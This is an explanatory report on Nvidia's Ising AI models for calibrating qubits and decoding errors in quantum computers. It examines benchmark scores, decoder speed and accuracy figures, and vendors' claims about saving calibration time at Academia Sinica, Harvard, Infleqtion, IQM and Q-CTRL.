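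Academia Sinica wants to use the agents mainly to test the chips it makes. It announced Taiwan's first home-built five-qubit superconducting computer in 2023. In June 2025, it produced high-quality qubits on 8-inch wafers, a standard size in the semiconductor industry, and opened facilities for making and testing quantum chips. It announced the 20-qubit computer in January 2026. The team can adjust qubit frequencies with a laser and is working on stacking chips to reduce unwanted interactions between qubits.

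The next task is to make such chips reliably. In June 2026, DIGITIMES's *Academia Sinica readies Taiwan-made quantum chip for engineering push* reported that the team now sees its work less as making laboratory breakthroughs than as building a scalable, reproducible manufacturing system. Engineers have to take many measurements of many chips to tell whether a process change improved the qubits or one chip just happened to be good.

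At MIT, Yankelevich and colleagues tested an agent on chips that nobody had measured before, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rather than Ising. On four fixed-frequency qubits, researchers had to step in to improve only four of the 40 target measurements. The agent did worse on a qubit with an adjustable frequency, where the signal was faint. It accepted a scan that had probably missed part of the signal, and a researcher had to point out the problem. An experienced person needs about a day to characterise a set of fixed-frequency qubits and about a week for adjustable ones. The agent was often slower, but it could work overnight.

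In chip testing, missing a healthy qubit is a more serious mistake than accepting a bad setting, which is the greater danger on a working quantum computer. A missed qubit could lead engineers to discard a good chip or abandon a good manufacturing change. Academia Sinica would therefore need to know how often its agents mistake their own calibration errors for chip defects. It could measure this on the five-qubit chip, whose properties its researchers can check by hand, before relying on the agents for larger chips.

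Academia Sinica has not announced that the agents have calibrated its 20-qubit chip. In April it said only that the five-qubit result shows "strong potential" for that use. It plans to open the testing platform to universities and companies in Taiwan, so outside users could eventually report how well the system works.

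## Calibrating neutral-atom machines: Harvard and Infleqtion

Infleqtion and, most likely, Harvard's engineering school use Ising Calibration on neutral-atom qubits, which are single atoms held by light. Nvidia listed both as users in April, but neither appears to have publicly described what the model does in its laboratory. The best public evidence is QCalEval, which includes 30 samples from neutral-atom experiments.

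Because atoms of the same kind are identical, a single microwave setting can serve a whole array. Most of the drift comes from the equipment around the atoms, such as lasers, mirrors and magnetic fields. One camera image measures every atom at once, so a fault can show up as a pattern across the array.

### Catching the atoms

The first stage is the magneto-optical trap, or MOT. Laser beams from several directions slow the atoms in a vacuum chamber, and a magnetic field steers them to the centre, where they form a cold, glowing cloud. The laser frequency has to be slightly below the one the atoms absorb best, so that an atom moving towards a beam absorbs more of its light and slows down.

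A common plot shows the cloud's brightness over time. In a working trap, the curve climbs, then levels off when atoms escape as fast as they arrive. If a laser has drifted or a beam is blocked, the curve levels off too low or never rises above the background, and the camera shows a dim, lopsided or missing cloud.

The laboratory then shines an array of optical tweezers into the cloud, and each tweezer catches one atom or none. According to PostQuantum's *Quantum Computing Modalities*, each catches an atom about half the time, so the machine photographs the array to find the occupied tweezers and moves atoms into the gaps.

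The same image can therefore be good or bad depending on when the camera took it. With 100 tweezers, a good first image has 50 bright spots, give or take 5. Thirty would point to a problem with the cloud or the tweezers. Once the atoms have moved into the finished pattern, even ten gaps may be too many. A vision-language model can't assess the image unless the prompt includes the stage it comes from.

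The spots should also be small, round and equally bright. Imperfect optics cause aberration, which smears the spots or gives them tails. Distorted or unequal tweezers hold atoms less well and shift the atoms' frequencies by different amounts. A Munich thesis by Tao describes how to use signals from the atoms to correct the shape of the light waves and even out the tweezers.

### Lasers, microwaves and the two-atom gate

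The qubit's two states are usually a pair of low-energy states whose energy difference corresponds to a microwave frequency. To check that frequency, the laboratory runs a Ramsey experiment, which uses two microwave pulses with a variable wait between them. The laboratory usually offsets the microwave frequency so that the signal oscillates at a known rate. With an offset of 1 kilohertz, a good plot shows one deep oscillation per millisecond of waiting.

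If the plot shows three cycles per millisecond, the frequency is wrong by 2 kilohertz in one direction or 4 in the other, even though the wave looks clean. A model can catch this error only if it is given the intended rate. Imperfect pulses or lost atoms can also make the wave shallow, even when the rate is right. On Infleqtion's machine, an atom in state 0 and an empty tweezer both look dark to the camera, but Infleqtion says a separate measurement can detect the loss.

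To find the frequency that excites atoms to a Rydberg state, the laboratory sweeps the laser and counts how many atoms remain in their tweezers, because tweezers usually push out atoms in Rydberg states. A good plot is flat and high except for one deep, narrow dip. A missing dip may mean the sweep covered the wrong range, and a shallow one may mean too little light is reaching the atoms. A Ramsey experiment with the same lasers then measures the remaining frequency error and how long the excitation stays coherent.

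The CZ gate comes last. An atom in a Rydberg state shifts the energy levels of its neighbour so far that the laser can't excite both. A shaped pulse uses this effect to perform the gate and returns the atoms to their original energy levels.

One way to test the gate is to run increasingly long sequences that should return the atoms to their starting state, and to plot the share that return. Infleqtion reports a two-qubit fidelity of 99.73%, "post-selected", meaning it excludes some runs, typically those in which an atom was lost. At that fidelity, and ignoring all other errors, about 87% of pairs would return after 50 gates (0.9973⁵⁰), compared with 36% at a fidelity of 98%. Software can fit a smooth decay curve reliably even when the gate is poor, so the model has to judge how steep the curve is.

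### A worked example: one shallow dip, two causes

A hypothetical machine holds 50 trapped atoms. The laboratory sweeps the Rydberg laser through 41 frequencies and takes four measurements at each, so every point on the plot covers 200 atoms. If each measurement takes one second, including loading, exciting and photographing the atoms, the scan takes just under three minutes.

Each laser pulse lasts t = 0.5 microseconds. At the right frequency, the probability of exciting an atom is

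P = sin²(πft)

Here f is the strength of the excitation in megahertz, and it should be 1, which gives P = 100%. Suppose every excited atom leaves its tweezer and another 2% of atoms get lost anyway. The share of survivors is then 0.98 × (1 − P). Here are a healthy scan and two faulty ones:

| Light reaching the atoms | Survivors far from the right frequency | Survivors at the right frequency |
|---|---|---|
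| Full strength on all 50 | 98% | 0% |
| f only 0.3 on all 50 | 98% | 78% |
| Full strength on 10, none on the other 40 | 98% | 78% |

In the second case, the light is too weak everywhere. In the third, the beam has moved and hits only one edge of the array. The two faults give dips of almost the same depth and width. The expected curves differ by less than 2 percentage points everywhere in the sweep, and the random scatter where they differ most is about 2 points.

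If the light is weak everywhere, the laboratory can raise the laser power or lengthen the pulse to about 1.7 microseconds. But if 40 atoms get no light, a longer pulse won't help, and someone has to realign the beam.

Sorting the same data by tweezer distinguishes weak light from a misaligned beam. At the centre of the dip, weak light leaves most tweezers with an atom in about three runs out of four, at random. The misaligned beam leaves ten neighbouring tweezers empty every time and the rest nearly always full. A person would see the difference at once on a map of the array, and a vision-language model might too, if the control software draws the map and sends it with the averaged plot.

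"Low contrast" is a correct diagnosis for both faulty scans and the name of a QCalEval failure scenario for this experiment. But a calibration agent can't decide what to do next from that label alone. If the model called either scan a success, the agent would store the right frequency, because the dip is in the right place, but the fault would reappear as a bad gate in the CZ test.

### Scores on 30 neutral-atom samples

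Cao and colleagues give diagnosis scores by type of experiment for four general models without example plots. Converted into correct answers, the neutral-atom results are:

| Experiment | Samples | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT loading | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Tweezer array | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rydberg spectroscopy (frequency scan) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
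| Rydberg Ramsey | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Microwave Ramsey | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| CZ benchmarking | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| All neutral-atom samples | 30 | 28 (93%) | 25 (83%) | 22 (73%) | 21 (70%) |
| Superconducting samples, for comparison | 198 | 134 (68%) | 118 (60%) | 118 (60%) | 92 (46%) |

All four models did better on neutral atoms than on superconducting qubits, but this may be because the neutral-atom part of the test contains more obvious failures, not because atoms are easier to calibrate. The superconducting part includes several experiments, such as single-shot readout, in which failures closely resemble successes.

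The rows for single experiments are very weak evidence of a model's accuracy, since two correct answers out of two are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 22% at the usual 95% confidence limit. Even the totals are imprecise, with 95% ranges of about 78% to 99% for Gemini's 28 out of 30 and about 51% to 85% for Qwen's 21.

In five of the six experiments, every general model almost always chose the wrong one of the four outcome labels for certain failures: the failed MOT, the aberrated tweezers, the low-contrast Rydberg scan, the miscalibrated CZ gate and both types of microwave failure described above. Yet Gemini diagnosed every MOT, tweezer and microwave sample correctly when the prompt listed specific status codes. An agent for a neutral-atom machine should therefore act on the diagnosis and give the outcome label little weight.

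Neither version of Ising Calibration has a published neutral-atom score. Nvidia gives only overall results on the benchmark's code page, and its announcement of version 1.5 lists neutral atoms among the training platforms without scoring them separately. Version 1 diagnosed 60 more plots correctly than Qwen, the model it is based on. Qwen had missed only nine neutral-atom samples, so at least 51 of the 60 additional correct diagnoses were for other hardware. Version 1's lead over Qwen is therefore mainly evidence about superconducting qubits.

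### Will the training carry over to atoms?

Some of what a model learns from circuit qubits should transfer to atoms. A Ramsey experiment produces the same kind of wave with either, so a model trained to recognize when a sweep is too short can do so for both. Version 1's training data also included synthetic plots of all six neutral-atom experiments, although Cao and colleagues don't say how many of the training entries these made up.

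Camera images are harder because a photograph of a tweezer array has no axes or fitted curve, and the sign of a fault may be a faint tail on a few spots. If the image-processing part of version 1, which Nvidia left unchanged, loses such small details, training the language part can't recover them. A laboratory could avoid this problem by using ordinary software to measure each spot's width and brightness and plot the results.

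The six experiments also leave out much of a neutral-atom laboratory's work. QCalEval has no neutral-atom Rabi scan and no test of how well the camera distinguishes bright atoms from dark ones. A laboratory would depend on what the model learned from the superconducting versions of both.

Labelled examples might help version 1.5, but QCalEval probably can't show whether they do for the tweezer and Rydberg frequency experiments. Each experiment has only two samples, and if one is a success and the other a failure, the in-context part of the test leaves out both.

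### What is known about Harvard

Nvidia's press release names Harvard's engineering school but no research group or kind of atom. QCalEval lists two Harvard co-authors, Giulia Semeghini and Charles Etienne Staub, which suggests that they are the most likely users.

Semeghini has written about using atom arrays to simulate materials. In many such simulations, the Rydberg lasers act on all the atoms continuously, and their frequency and strength determine which material the array imitates. If either setting is slightly wrong, the array imitates a different material, and the result may still look normal. If the Harvard researchers use their array this way, reliable readings of Rydberg scans would be more useful to them than readings of CZ tests.

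### Infleqtion and its Sqale computer

Daniel C. Cole, Infleqtion's co-author on QCalEval, thanks his colleagues Garrett Hickman, Kevin Kuper, David Mason and Peter Mitchell for their contributions. The paper doesn't specify what he or they contributed.

It is also unclear who supplied the neutral-atom data. The paper's appendix lists the experiments under a heading about provenance, but gives only the platform and the number of samples. The two publications the paper cites for partners' data, from IQM and the underground experiment at Fermilab, both concern superconducting qubits. Harvard and Infleqtion are the obvious candidates among the co-authors' institutions. The CZ plots may have come from Infleqtion, which builds computers that run on CZ gates, but that is a guess. Cao and colleagues also don't say how many of the 30 samples come from real machines.

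There is no public evidence that Infleqtion has run Ising Calibration on Sqale, its neutral-atom computer. The company's article on Ising covers only Ising Decoding, which Infleqtion tested in simulation. EconoTimes' *Infleqtion Plans to Link Sqale Quantum System to Nvidia Supercomputer* reported on 1 December 2026 that Infleqtion plans to install a Sqale at Nvidia's quantum research centre. The planned work includes error correction and fast data exchange with GPUs, but the article doesn't mention calibration.

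Infleqtion will soon have more reason to automate calibration. It has scheduled two more installations for 2027, one in Illinois and one at Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre, and its engineers can't be at every site whenever a laser drifts.

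## Decoding errors: Infleqtion and IQM

Of the headline adopters, only Infleqtion and IQM are on Nvidia's list for Ising Decoding. Infleqtion has tested the model in simulation, on a kind of error that Nvidia's training did not cover. The evidence that IQM uses the decoder comes from Nvidia. *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for surface codes* (Chamberland, Olle and colleagues, 2026) explains how the decoder works and reports Nvidia's own simulations, whose results are more mixed than the launch figures.

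### The surface code and its distance

The two decoding models from April work on the surface code, which arranges physical qubits in a square grid. A code of distance d stores one logical qubit in d² data qubits and has d² − 1 check qubits, which the machine measures every round. Each check covers two or four neighbouring data qubits. Half the checks detect flips between 0 and 1, and the rest detect phase errors, which change how the two parts of a superposition combine.

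The distance is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the logical qubit without triggering a check. A code with an odd distance can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors. If the physical error rate p is below about 0.7%, a larger code fails less often. Chamberland and colleagues fitted a formula to simulations with PyMatching, the standard open-source decoder:

logical error rate ≈ 0.0194 × d × (117p)^((d+1)/2)

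At p = 0.003, or three errors per thousand operations, it gives these approximate values:

| Distance | Physical qubits | Errors the code can always correct | Logical error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 161 | 4 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 13 | 337 | 6 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 21 | 881 | 10 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 31 | 1,921 | 15 | 1 in 32 million |

The protection requires many qubits. According to the review *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026), the code distance grows only with the square root of the number of qubits, so doubling the distance takes about four times as many qubits.

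### How a matching decoder chooses

In a single row of five data qubits from a distance-5 code, there is a check between each pair of neighbours. If only the checks at the two ends of the row find a mismatch, either the two outer qubits flipped or the three inner ones did, since both give the same syndrome. If each qubit flips with a probability of 0.003, two particular flips have a probability of 9 in a million and three have 27 in a billion. The decoder should therefore correct for two flips, which are about 330 times more likely, but the logical qubit fails if three qubits flipped.

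PyMatching makes this choice for the whole grid. It marks every place where a check result changed from one round to the next, then pairs the marks with each other or with the edge of the grid. An error with probability P has a weight of −log P, so the most likely explanation has the lowest total weight.

If a check gives a wrong result once, the result changes and then changes back in the next round, leaving two marks at the same position. PyMatching therefore matches marks in three dimensions, two across the grid and one in time.

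The time this takes depends heavily on the number of marks. At distance 13, PyMatching took 3.4 microseconds per round on one processor at p = 0.003, and 10 microseconds at p = 0.006. Its "correlated" mode, which accounts for errors that trigger both types of check, makes fewer mistakes but is slower, at 9.1 microseconds per round for distance 13 and p = 0.003.

### What the neural network removes first

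Most marks come from isolated errors nearby that are easy to identify. Ising Decoding removes these marks, leaving fewer for PyMatching to match. *Fully convolutional 3D neural network decoders for surface codes* (2025) had already studied networks of this kind with PyMatching as a possible second stage.

The network takes in a block of check results that is d positions wide, d positions high and as many rounds deep as the laboratory chooses. For each position, it receives four numbers. Two indicate whether a check of each type changed, and two describe the checks at that point in the grid. It outputs four probabilities for each position, two for errors on the data qubit and two for misread checks.

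The network calculates its answers with small filters that each cover 3 × 3 × 3 positions. Each layer extends the region that can influence an answer by one position on every side. The fast model has four layers, so each answer depends on a block of 9 × 9 × 9 positions. The accurate model has six layers and a block of 13 × 13 × 13. Because the same filters apply everywhere, a network trained on small blocks also runs on larger codes.

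Nvidia trained the networks on simulated errors, for which the right corrections are known. In the paper's experiments, each of 100 training passes used about 67 million simulated blocks.

After the network runs, the software deletes the marks that the network's corrections account for, and PyMatching handles the rest. At distance 21 and p = 0.006, PyMatching alone took 29.95 microseconds per round. With the fast model, the network took 1.87 microseconds and PyMatching took 11.30. The total of 13.17 microseconds is 2.27 times faster than PyMatching alone.

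The network can also make decoding worse. Chamberland and colleagues found that most of the logical failures that remained after it ran involved a chain of errors across more than half the code. Any decoder that looks for the fewest errors will complete such a chain instead of undoing it, so a better second stage can't correct these failures. With PyMatching in correlated mode, the small networks made the results worse, while a network with 43 million parameters improved them only up to distance 13.

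### "2.5 times faster and 3 times more accurate"

Nvidia's headline figures come from two models and two code sizes. According to Nvidia's launch post, at distance 13 and p = 0.003, the fast model with PyMatching is 2.5 times faster than PyMatching alone but only 1.11 times more accurate, meaning that PyMatching alone has 1.11 times the logical error rate. The accurate model is 2.25 times faster and 1.53 times more accurate. The threefold accuracy gain in the headline is for the accurate model at distance 31.

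The paper has less favourable figures for some of the same conditions. In this table, a number above 1 means better than standard PyMatching alone:

| Test | Fast model: accuracy | Fast model: speed | Accurate model: accuracy | Accurate model: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post, distance 13, p = 0.003 | 1.11 | 2.5 | 1.53 | 2.25 |
| Paper, distance 13, p = 0.003 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
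| Paper, distance 21, p = 0.003 | 0.70 | 1.88 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Paper, distance 31, p = 0.003 | 1.37* | 1.98 | 3.02* | 1.97 |
| Paper, distance 31, p = 0.006 | 1.44 | 2.75 | 3.21 | 3.42 |

\* Extrapolated by Chamberland and colleagues.

In the paper, both models made decoding slower at distance 13 and p = 0.003. One likely reason this disagrees with the launch post is that the paper timed blocks of 13 rounds, while the post gives 104 rounds for the accurate model. Every GPU job has some fixed overhead, and a longer block spreads it over more rounds. The noise models may also differ. Nvidia describes the released models on its product page as suited to SI1000, a noise model based on superconducting hardware, but the paper's simulations used a simpler one.

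The paper's threefold accuracy gain is an extrapolation. At distance 31 and p = 0.003, failures are so rare that counting enough of them in simulation takes a great deal of computation. The extrapolated values also don't follow the trend at smaller distances. The fast model's accuracy ratio falls steadily from 1.43 at distance 5 to 0.70 at distance 21, then jumps to 1.37 at distance 31. The accurate model's ratio stays between 1.17 and 1.32 from distance 13 to 21, then jumps to 3.02 at distance 31. The gain may be real, but the simulations at smaller distances give little reason to expect it.

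The simulated threefold gain is at an error rate of p = 0.006, just below the point where the surface code stops helping. By the formula above, a distance-31 code, which uses 1,921 physical qubits, would still fail about once in 500 at that rate with standard PyMatching. The networks look better at this rate partly because Nvidia trained them on it. Chamberland and colleagues expect that training at lower error rates would improve results at those rates, so a company with better hardware should probably retrain the model.

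An accuracy gain can be compared with the gain from adding qubits. By the formula, going from distance 13 to 15 at p = 0.003 takes 112 more physical qubits and cuts the logical error rate about 2.5-fold. The accurate model's 1.53-fold gain is equivalent to roughly half that step. A threefold gain at distance 31 would be equivalent to slightly more than a step to distance 33, which takes 256 more qubits.

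### When the decoder falls behind

Nvidia measured 2.33 microseconds per round for the accurate model with PyMatching on a GB300, one of its data-centre GPUs. A superconducting machine may complete a round in 1 microsecond. After 1,000 rounds, the decoder's lag is

1,000 × (2.33 − 1) microseconds = 1.33 milliseconds

The delay matters whenever the next operation depends on the decoded result, as it does in most useful algorithms. The machine must keep correcting errors while it waits, so it produces another 1,330 rounds of data in those 1.33 milliseconds. If each later decision depends on the data produced during the previous wait, the next wait lasts 3.1 milliseconds and the one after that lasts 7.2 milliseconds. Each wait is 2.33 times as long as the last, and the tenth lasts 2.7 seconds.

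The decoder can easily keep up with a neutral-atom machine that has 60-microsecond readout. The machine needs at least 60 milliseconds for 1,000 rounds, and the decoder processes them in 2.33 milliseconds, so the decoder is idle about 96% of the time. PyMatching alone would also keep up, since it took 29 microseconds per round in Nvidia's test even at distance 31 and p = 0.003. Infleqtion says fast decoding becomes more pressing as readout gets faster. At 60 microseconds, though, the company could still use a slower and more accurate decoder for each logical qubit.

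Superconducting machines can avoid the growing backlog by splitting the record into overlapping blocks and decoding several at once, though each decision still has to wait for its own block. In the paper's example at distance 13 and p = 0.006, PyMatching alone would need eight parallel decoders, and the fast model with PyMatching would need five.

Nvidia projects that 13 GB300 GPUs could bring the fast model down to 0.11 microseconds per round at distance 13. Four GPUs would be enough for 0.18 microseconds per round, because each can process several blocks at once, so a laboratory might not need all 13. The 0.11-microsecond figure covers only the neural network. It excludes communication delays between two stages of the parallel scheme, as well as PyMatching, which took another 1.32 microseconds per round after the fast model at p = 0.003. PyMatching would need several processors of its own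 to keep up with a machine that runs one round per microsecond.

### Infleqtion's test with leaking atoms

Infleqtion mainly wanted to know whether the decoder would still work when atoms leave the two states used for computing, which is called leakage. Standard error models don't include leakage. Infleqtion distinguishes three cases: the atom looks dark to the camera, like a 0; it looks bright, like a 1; or it escapes its tweezer.

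Leakage is hard to decode because it persists. An ordinary flip changes the results of neighbouring checks once, but a leaked atom can disturb them round after round. If it makes four checks completely random, about two of them will change in every round until the atom is reset or replaced. A decoder designed only for flips will treat this as a series of separate errors.

Infleqtion connected Ising Decoding to Leaky, its simulator for leakage errors. It simulated a distance-9 surface code in a memory experiment, which prepares a logical qubit, runs repeated checks and then tests whether the stored state survived. The simulation kept ordinary errors at a constant rate and added leakage. Infleqtion ran it 262,144 times in each of two bases, one to test for bit flips and the other for phase errors.

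The company used Nvidia's pre-trained model without further training. It reports "competitive logical error rates" with leakage included, and substantially faster decoding. The article's text doesn't state how much faster, or whether the test used the fast or the accurate model. The choice of model matters because, in Nvidia's paper, the accurate model cut the logical error rate 1.90-fold at distance 9 and p = 0.003, while the fast model cut it only 1.10-fold.

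There are enough runs to show a big difference between decoders. If one run in a thousand failed, there would be about 262 failures per basis, with a standard error of 16, or 6%. For two decoders tested on separate runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 9%, so a 1.11-fold improvement could easily be chance, though a 1.5-fold improvement would be obvious.

The result is encouraging because the model was handling leakage it had never encountered in training, for a type of hardware that SI1000 doesn't describe. But Infleqtion tested it only in simulations, which the company calls "heuristic". On a real machine, leakage may vary across the array or rise and fall with laser power. The test also covered only storage, as did Nvidia's. Chamberland and colleagues leave operations between logical qubits to future work.

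### Turning leakage into erasure

Infleqtion's next idea is to give the decoder the locations of atoms that have leaked or disappeared. An error at a known location, called an erasure, is much easier to correct than a hidden one. In the three-qubit code described earlier, two hidden flips cause a wrong correction, but with the locations of two missing qubits, the decoder can still get the right value from the third. A code of distance d can correct (d − 1)/2 hidden errors but d − 1 erasures, so a distance-9 code can recover from four hidden errors or eight erasures.

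A matching decoder can use this information by changing its weights. An ordinary error with a probability of 0.003 has a weight of 5.8. Once the machine detects that an atom is missing, an error there has a probability of about 0.5, and its weight drops to 0.7. PyMatching is then much more likely to choose explanations that pass through that position.

Infleqtion plans to detect lost or leaked atoms, mark their positions as erasures, train Ising Decoding on this additional information and pass the simpler problem to the main decoder. The paper's version of the network has no input for a missing atom, so Infleqtion would probably have to add one and retrain the model. Nvidia's training framework generates simulated data from a user-supplied noise model. Infleqtion would also need training data that includes leakage, which Leaky might be able to provide.

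### Did Infleqtion reach 30 logical qubits?

In March, Infleqtion (2026) said its roadmap called for more than 30 logical qubits by 2026 and more than 100 by 2028. In April, Quantum Computing Report (2026) put the first target at 30 by the end of the year, up from 12. In September, Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms on Sqale. However, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that the run used a distance-2 code, which detects errors but can't correct them.

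A distance-2 code can detect an error but not locate it. If two qubits should match and don't, either could have flipped. The usual response is to discard the run, which works only for short computations. If each of the 80 atoms had a 1% chance of causing a detected error, about 45% of runs would survive (0.99⁸⁰), but only about 3 in 10,000 would survive if the computation were ten times as long.

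Ising Decoding's surface-code models had no role in such an experiment. Thirty separate surface codes of distance 2 would need 120 data atoms, more than Infleqtion used in total, so the company must have chosen a denser code. Thirty logical qubits at distance 9, the distance it simulated, would need 4,830 atoms. Infleqtion has met its target for the number of logical qubits but has not yet demonstrated the kind of error correction for which it tested Nvidia's decoder.

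Infleqtion's roadmap lists loss correction as the step after error detection. A distance-2 code can correct one erasure, so if the machine can detect which atom it lost, it may be able to save the run. Infleqtion says its longer-term goal is more than 1,000 logical qubits by 2030.

Infleqtion has not committed to a single supplier of decoders. In September, it also signed a memorandum with Riverlane, a British error-correction company, to combine Riverlane's real-time technology with its own hardware and software (Infleqtion, 2026). The Sqale that Infleqtion plans to install at Nvidia's research centre will connect to a supercomputer with 576 GPUs, according to EconoTimes. Infleqtion could use that installation to test Ising Decoding on errors from real atoms.

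On 2 December, Ur Rehman (2026) reported in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* that another company, Quantinuum, had performed a logical computation on Helios, its trapped-ion machine, while a GPU connected through NVQLink decoded the errors. This shows that the connection can work during a computation, but it is not evidence for Ising Decoding, since the report does not identify that model as the decoder.

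### What IQM could use the decoder for

Nvidia's launch post and product page don't describe a test of Ising Decoding on IQM hardware, and IQM's April announcement is about calibration. None of these sources specifies which decoding model IQM runs, which error-correcting code it runs the model on, or whether it has used real data.

For now, the size of IQM's machines limits what the company can do with the decoder. A 20-qubit chip could hold one distance-3 logical qubit, which takes 17 qubits, if the layout allows it. A 150-qubit system could hold one distance-7 logical qubit, which takes 97. Chamberland and colleagues found that at small distances PyMatching is faster without the neural network, because the network takes longer to run than the time it saves.

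IQM might still gain accuracy from the decoder. In simulations at distance 5 and p = 0.003, the fast model cut the logical error rate by a factor of 1.43 and the accurate model by a factor of 1.71. IQM could test this on recorded data without time pressure. To use the decoder during a computation, it would also have to solve the backlog problem, which is much harder on a superconducting machine than on Infleqtion's atom-based one.

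Another part of Nvidia's paper may be just as relevant to IQM. PyMatching needs the rate of each kind of error as input, but these rates change as a chip drifts. Chamberland and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate 25 error rates from the syndrome data that the machine already produces. In simulation, standard PyMatching did almost as well with these estimates as with the true rates, and the correlated mode did slightly better. A company could use such estimates to update its decoder between calibrations, or to train Ising Decoding on errors closer to those of its own chip.

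### The colour-code model and November's new algorithm

In July 2026, Nvidia released a decoding model for colour codes, another family of error-correcting codes. Colour codes make many logical operations simpler, because the machine can perform them by acting on each physical qubit separately. But they are harder to decode, because a single flip can trigger three checks instead of two, so the decoder can't simply pair the triggered checks.

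The new model has 17 layers and 2.9 million parameters. As before, it removes local errors and leaves the rest to a conventional decoder. The leading conventional decoder for colour codes is Chromobius. Quantum Computing Report says that in a simulated memory test at distance 31 and p = 0.003, the new model cut the logical error rate 347.7-fold and ran 7.3 times faster than Chromobius alone. Nvidia ran the test on a DGX GB300 system.

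The 348-fold gain depends on the code being very large. If the model's advantage grew by the same factor with every step from distance 1 to 31, a factor of only 1.48 per step would produce it. A laboratory with a small colour code should therefore expect a much smaller gain. The comparison is with another colour-code decoder, so it doesn't show that colour codes now outperform surface codes.

In November, Nvidia announced "up to 13,000x faster decoding" for error-correction research. The speedup comes from a new search algorithm in its CUDA-Q software, and Nvidia did not present the algorithm as an Ising model. *TCBP+JOBS* (Howe, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first estimates how likely each error is, repeatedly updating the estimates until they fit the checks better. It learns from how these estimates change, then uses the results to guide many GPU searches at once.

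The comparison is with Tesseract, a slow but very accurate decoder. The new method was 10 to 7,400 times faster than Tesseract when Tesseract ran on its faster settings. The 13,000-fold speedup applies only to one of Tesseract's slowest settings and to bivariate-bicycle codes, which pack several logical qubits into one block. In that comparison, the ratio of the two methods' logical error rates ranged from 0.97 to 1.57, so they were not always equally accurate. The new method's logical error rate was up to 4.5 times lower than Tesseract's on the largest codes in the study.

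Howe and colleagues also tested operations between logical qubits, which the April surface-code study did not cover. Their method can return a result within milliseconds, which they consider fast enough for machines with slow logical operations. An operation on a surface code of distance d typically takes about d rounds. At distance 13, that is about 0.8 milliseconds on an atom machine with 60-microsecond readout, but 13 microseconds on a superconducting machine with 1-microsecond rounds. The November algorithm is therefore a more realistic option for Infleqtion than for IQM.

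## Whether calibration takes hours instead of days

Nvidia has not published a measurement to support its claim that Ising cuts calibration from days to hours. Automated systems can tune much of a superconducting chip within hours, but the best-documented examples don't depend on Ising. Among users outside the seven headline adopters, only Aegiq credits Ising with a specific saving, which is in engineers' time, not calibration time.

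### A claim without a baseline

In its April press release, Nvidia said Ising Calibration lets AI agents automate continuous calibration, "reducing the time needed from days to hours". It did not name the QPU, the number of qubits, the error rate that counted as calibrated or the method that took days. In the launch post, Nvidia gave scores for reading plots but no calibration times. On its product page, Nvidia calls current methods too slow but doesn't say how long they take. In July, Nvidia put "fully automated" calibration in the title of its post on version 1.5 but did not report a run on any quantum computer.

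The missing baseline matters because software can run overnight. A calibration that needs 24 hours of work takes one expert three working days. A script that works no faster than the expert would finish by the next morning, and its maker could still advertise a cut from days to hours. To show that Ising itself saves time, Nvidia would have to compare it with existing software that runs unattended.

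Companies were selling calibration software before Ising. In May 2025, the chipmaker QuantWare promised customers that Q-CTRL's software would cut test times "from days to hours", according to The Quantum Insider's *QuantWare, Q-CTRL Partner to Simplify The Deployment of Large-scale Quantum Computers*. That announcement contained no measurements either.

### An agent against an expert, without Ising

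*Vibe Calibration* has the most detailed comparison of an agent with an expert. Its agent relies on numerical checks instead of Ising.

| Measure | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 16 qubits | 3.8 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Time for all 112 qubits | 18 to 24 hours (estimate) | 4.7 hours |
| Qubits with a valid T1 | 112 | 108 |
| Qubits with a valid superposition lifetime | 110 | 102 |
| Median T1 | 95.7 microseconds | 96.2 microseconds |
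| Median superposition lifetime | 14.4 microseconds | 7.9 microseconds |

For the 16-qubit comparison, the researchers picked qubits at random and had one expert and the agent follow the same steps on the same hardware. The agent was 6.3 times faster, and the results agreed for 14 qubits. The other two differed only in the strength of the readout pulse, and the agent's choice was slightly better. The researchers estimated, rather than measured, the expert's time for the full chip, but the estimate is reasonable because 112 qubits would take about 27 hours at the expert's measured pace of 14.3 minutes per qubit.

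The agent therefore did two or three days' work in under five hours, but not to the expert's standard. It lost four qubits, and superpositions lasted only about half as long at its settings as at the expert's. The expert had tuned each qubit to the point where magnetic noise affects it least, while the agent stopped near that point. Going further would have taken more time. The run also left out two-qubit gates, which are usually the slowest part of calibration. Although the researchers describe the run as free of human intervention, someone had to reconnect cables during the first 1.2 hours.

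### Q-CTRL's 21-qubit chip

Guilmart and Shih (2026) report in *Beyond the "Big Model"* that Q-CTRL's Boulder Opal Scale Up tuned a 21-qubit QuantWare chip in "a few hours" without human help or prior information about the chip. A team of experts had already calibrated the chip by hand, and Q-CTRL says its software doubled the median gate fidelity they had achieved and revived a qubit they had given up on.

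The doubling can't be literal, because half of the 99.88% median fidelity that Q-CTRL reports for single-qubit gates is 49.94%, far too low for an expert team. Q-CTRL probably means that it halved the error, from about 0.24% per gate to 0.12%. Guilmart and Shih don't say how long the experts took, so the result is evidence of better tuning but not of time saved. They also give no fidelity for two-qubit gates.

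They don't credit Ising with any of this. They write that Ising "can provide" models for interpreting data in a new version of the product, and that a planned installation for the US consortium Elevate Quantum will be a good place to test what it can help achieve. Quantum Computing Report (2026) described the Ising integration and the 21-qubit result in the same short article, so readers could easily assume that one produced the other. The 50-fold cut in communication delays that the article also mentions came from NVQLink, not Ising.

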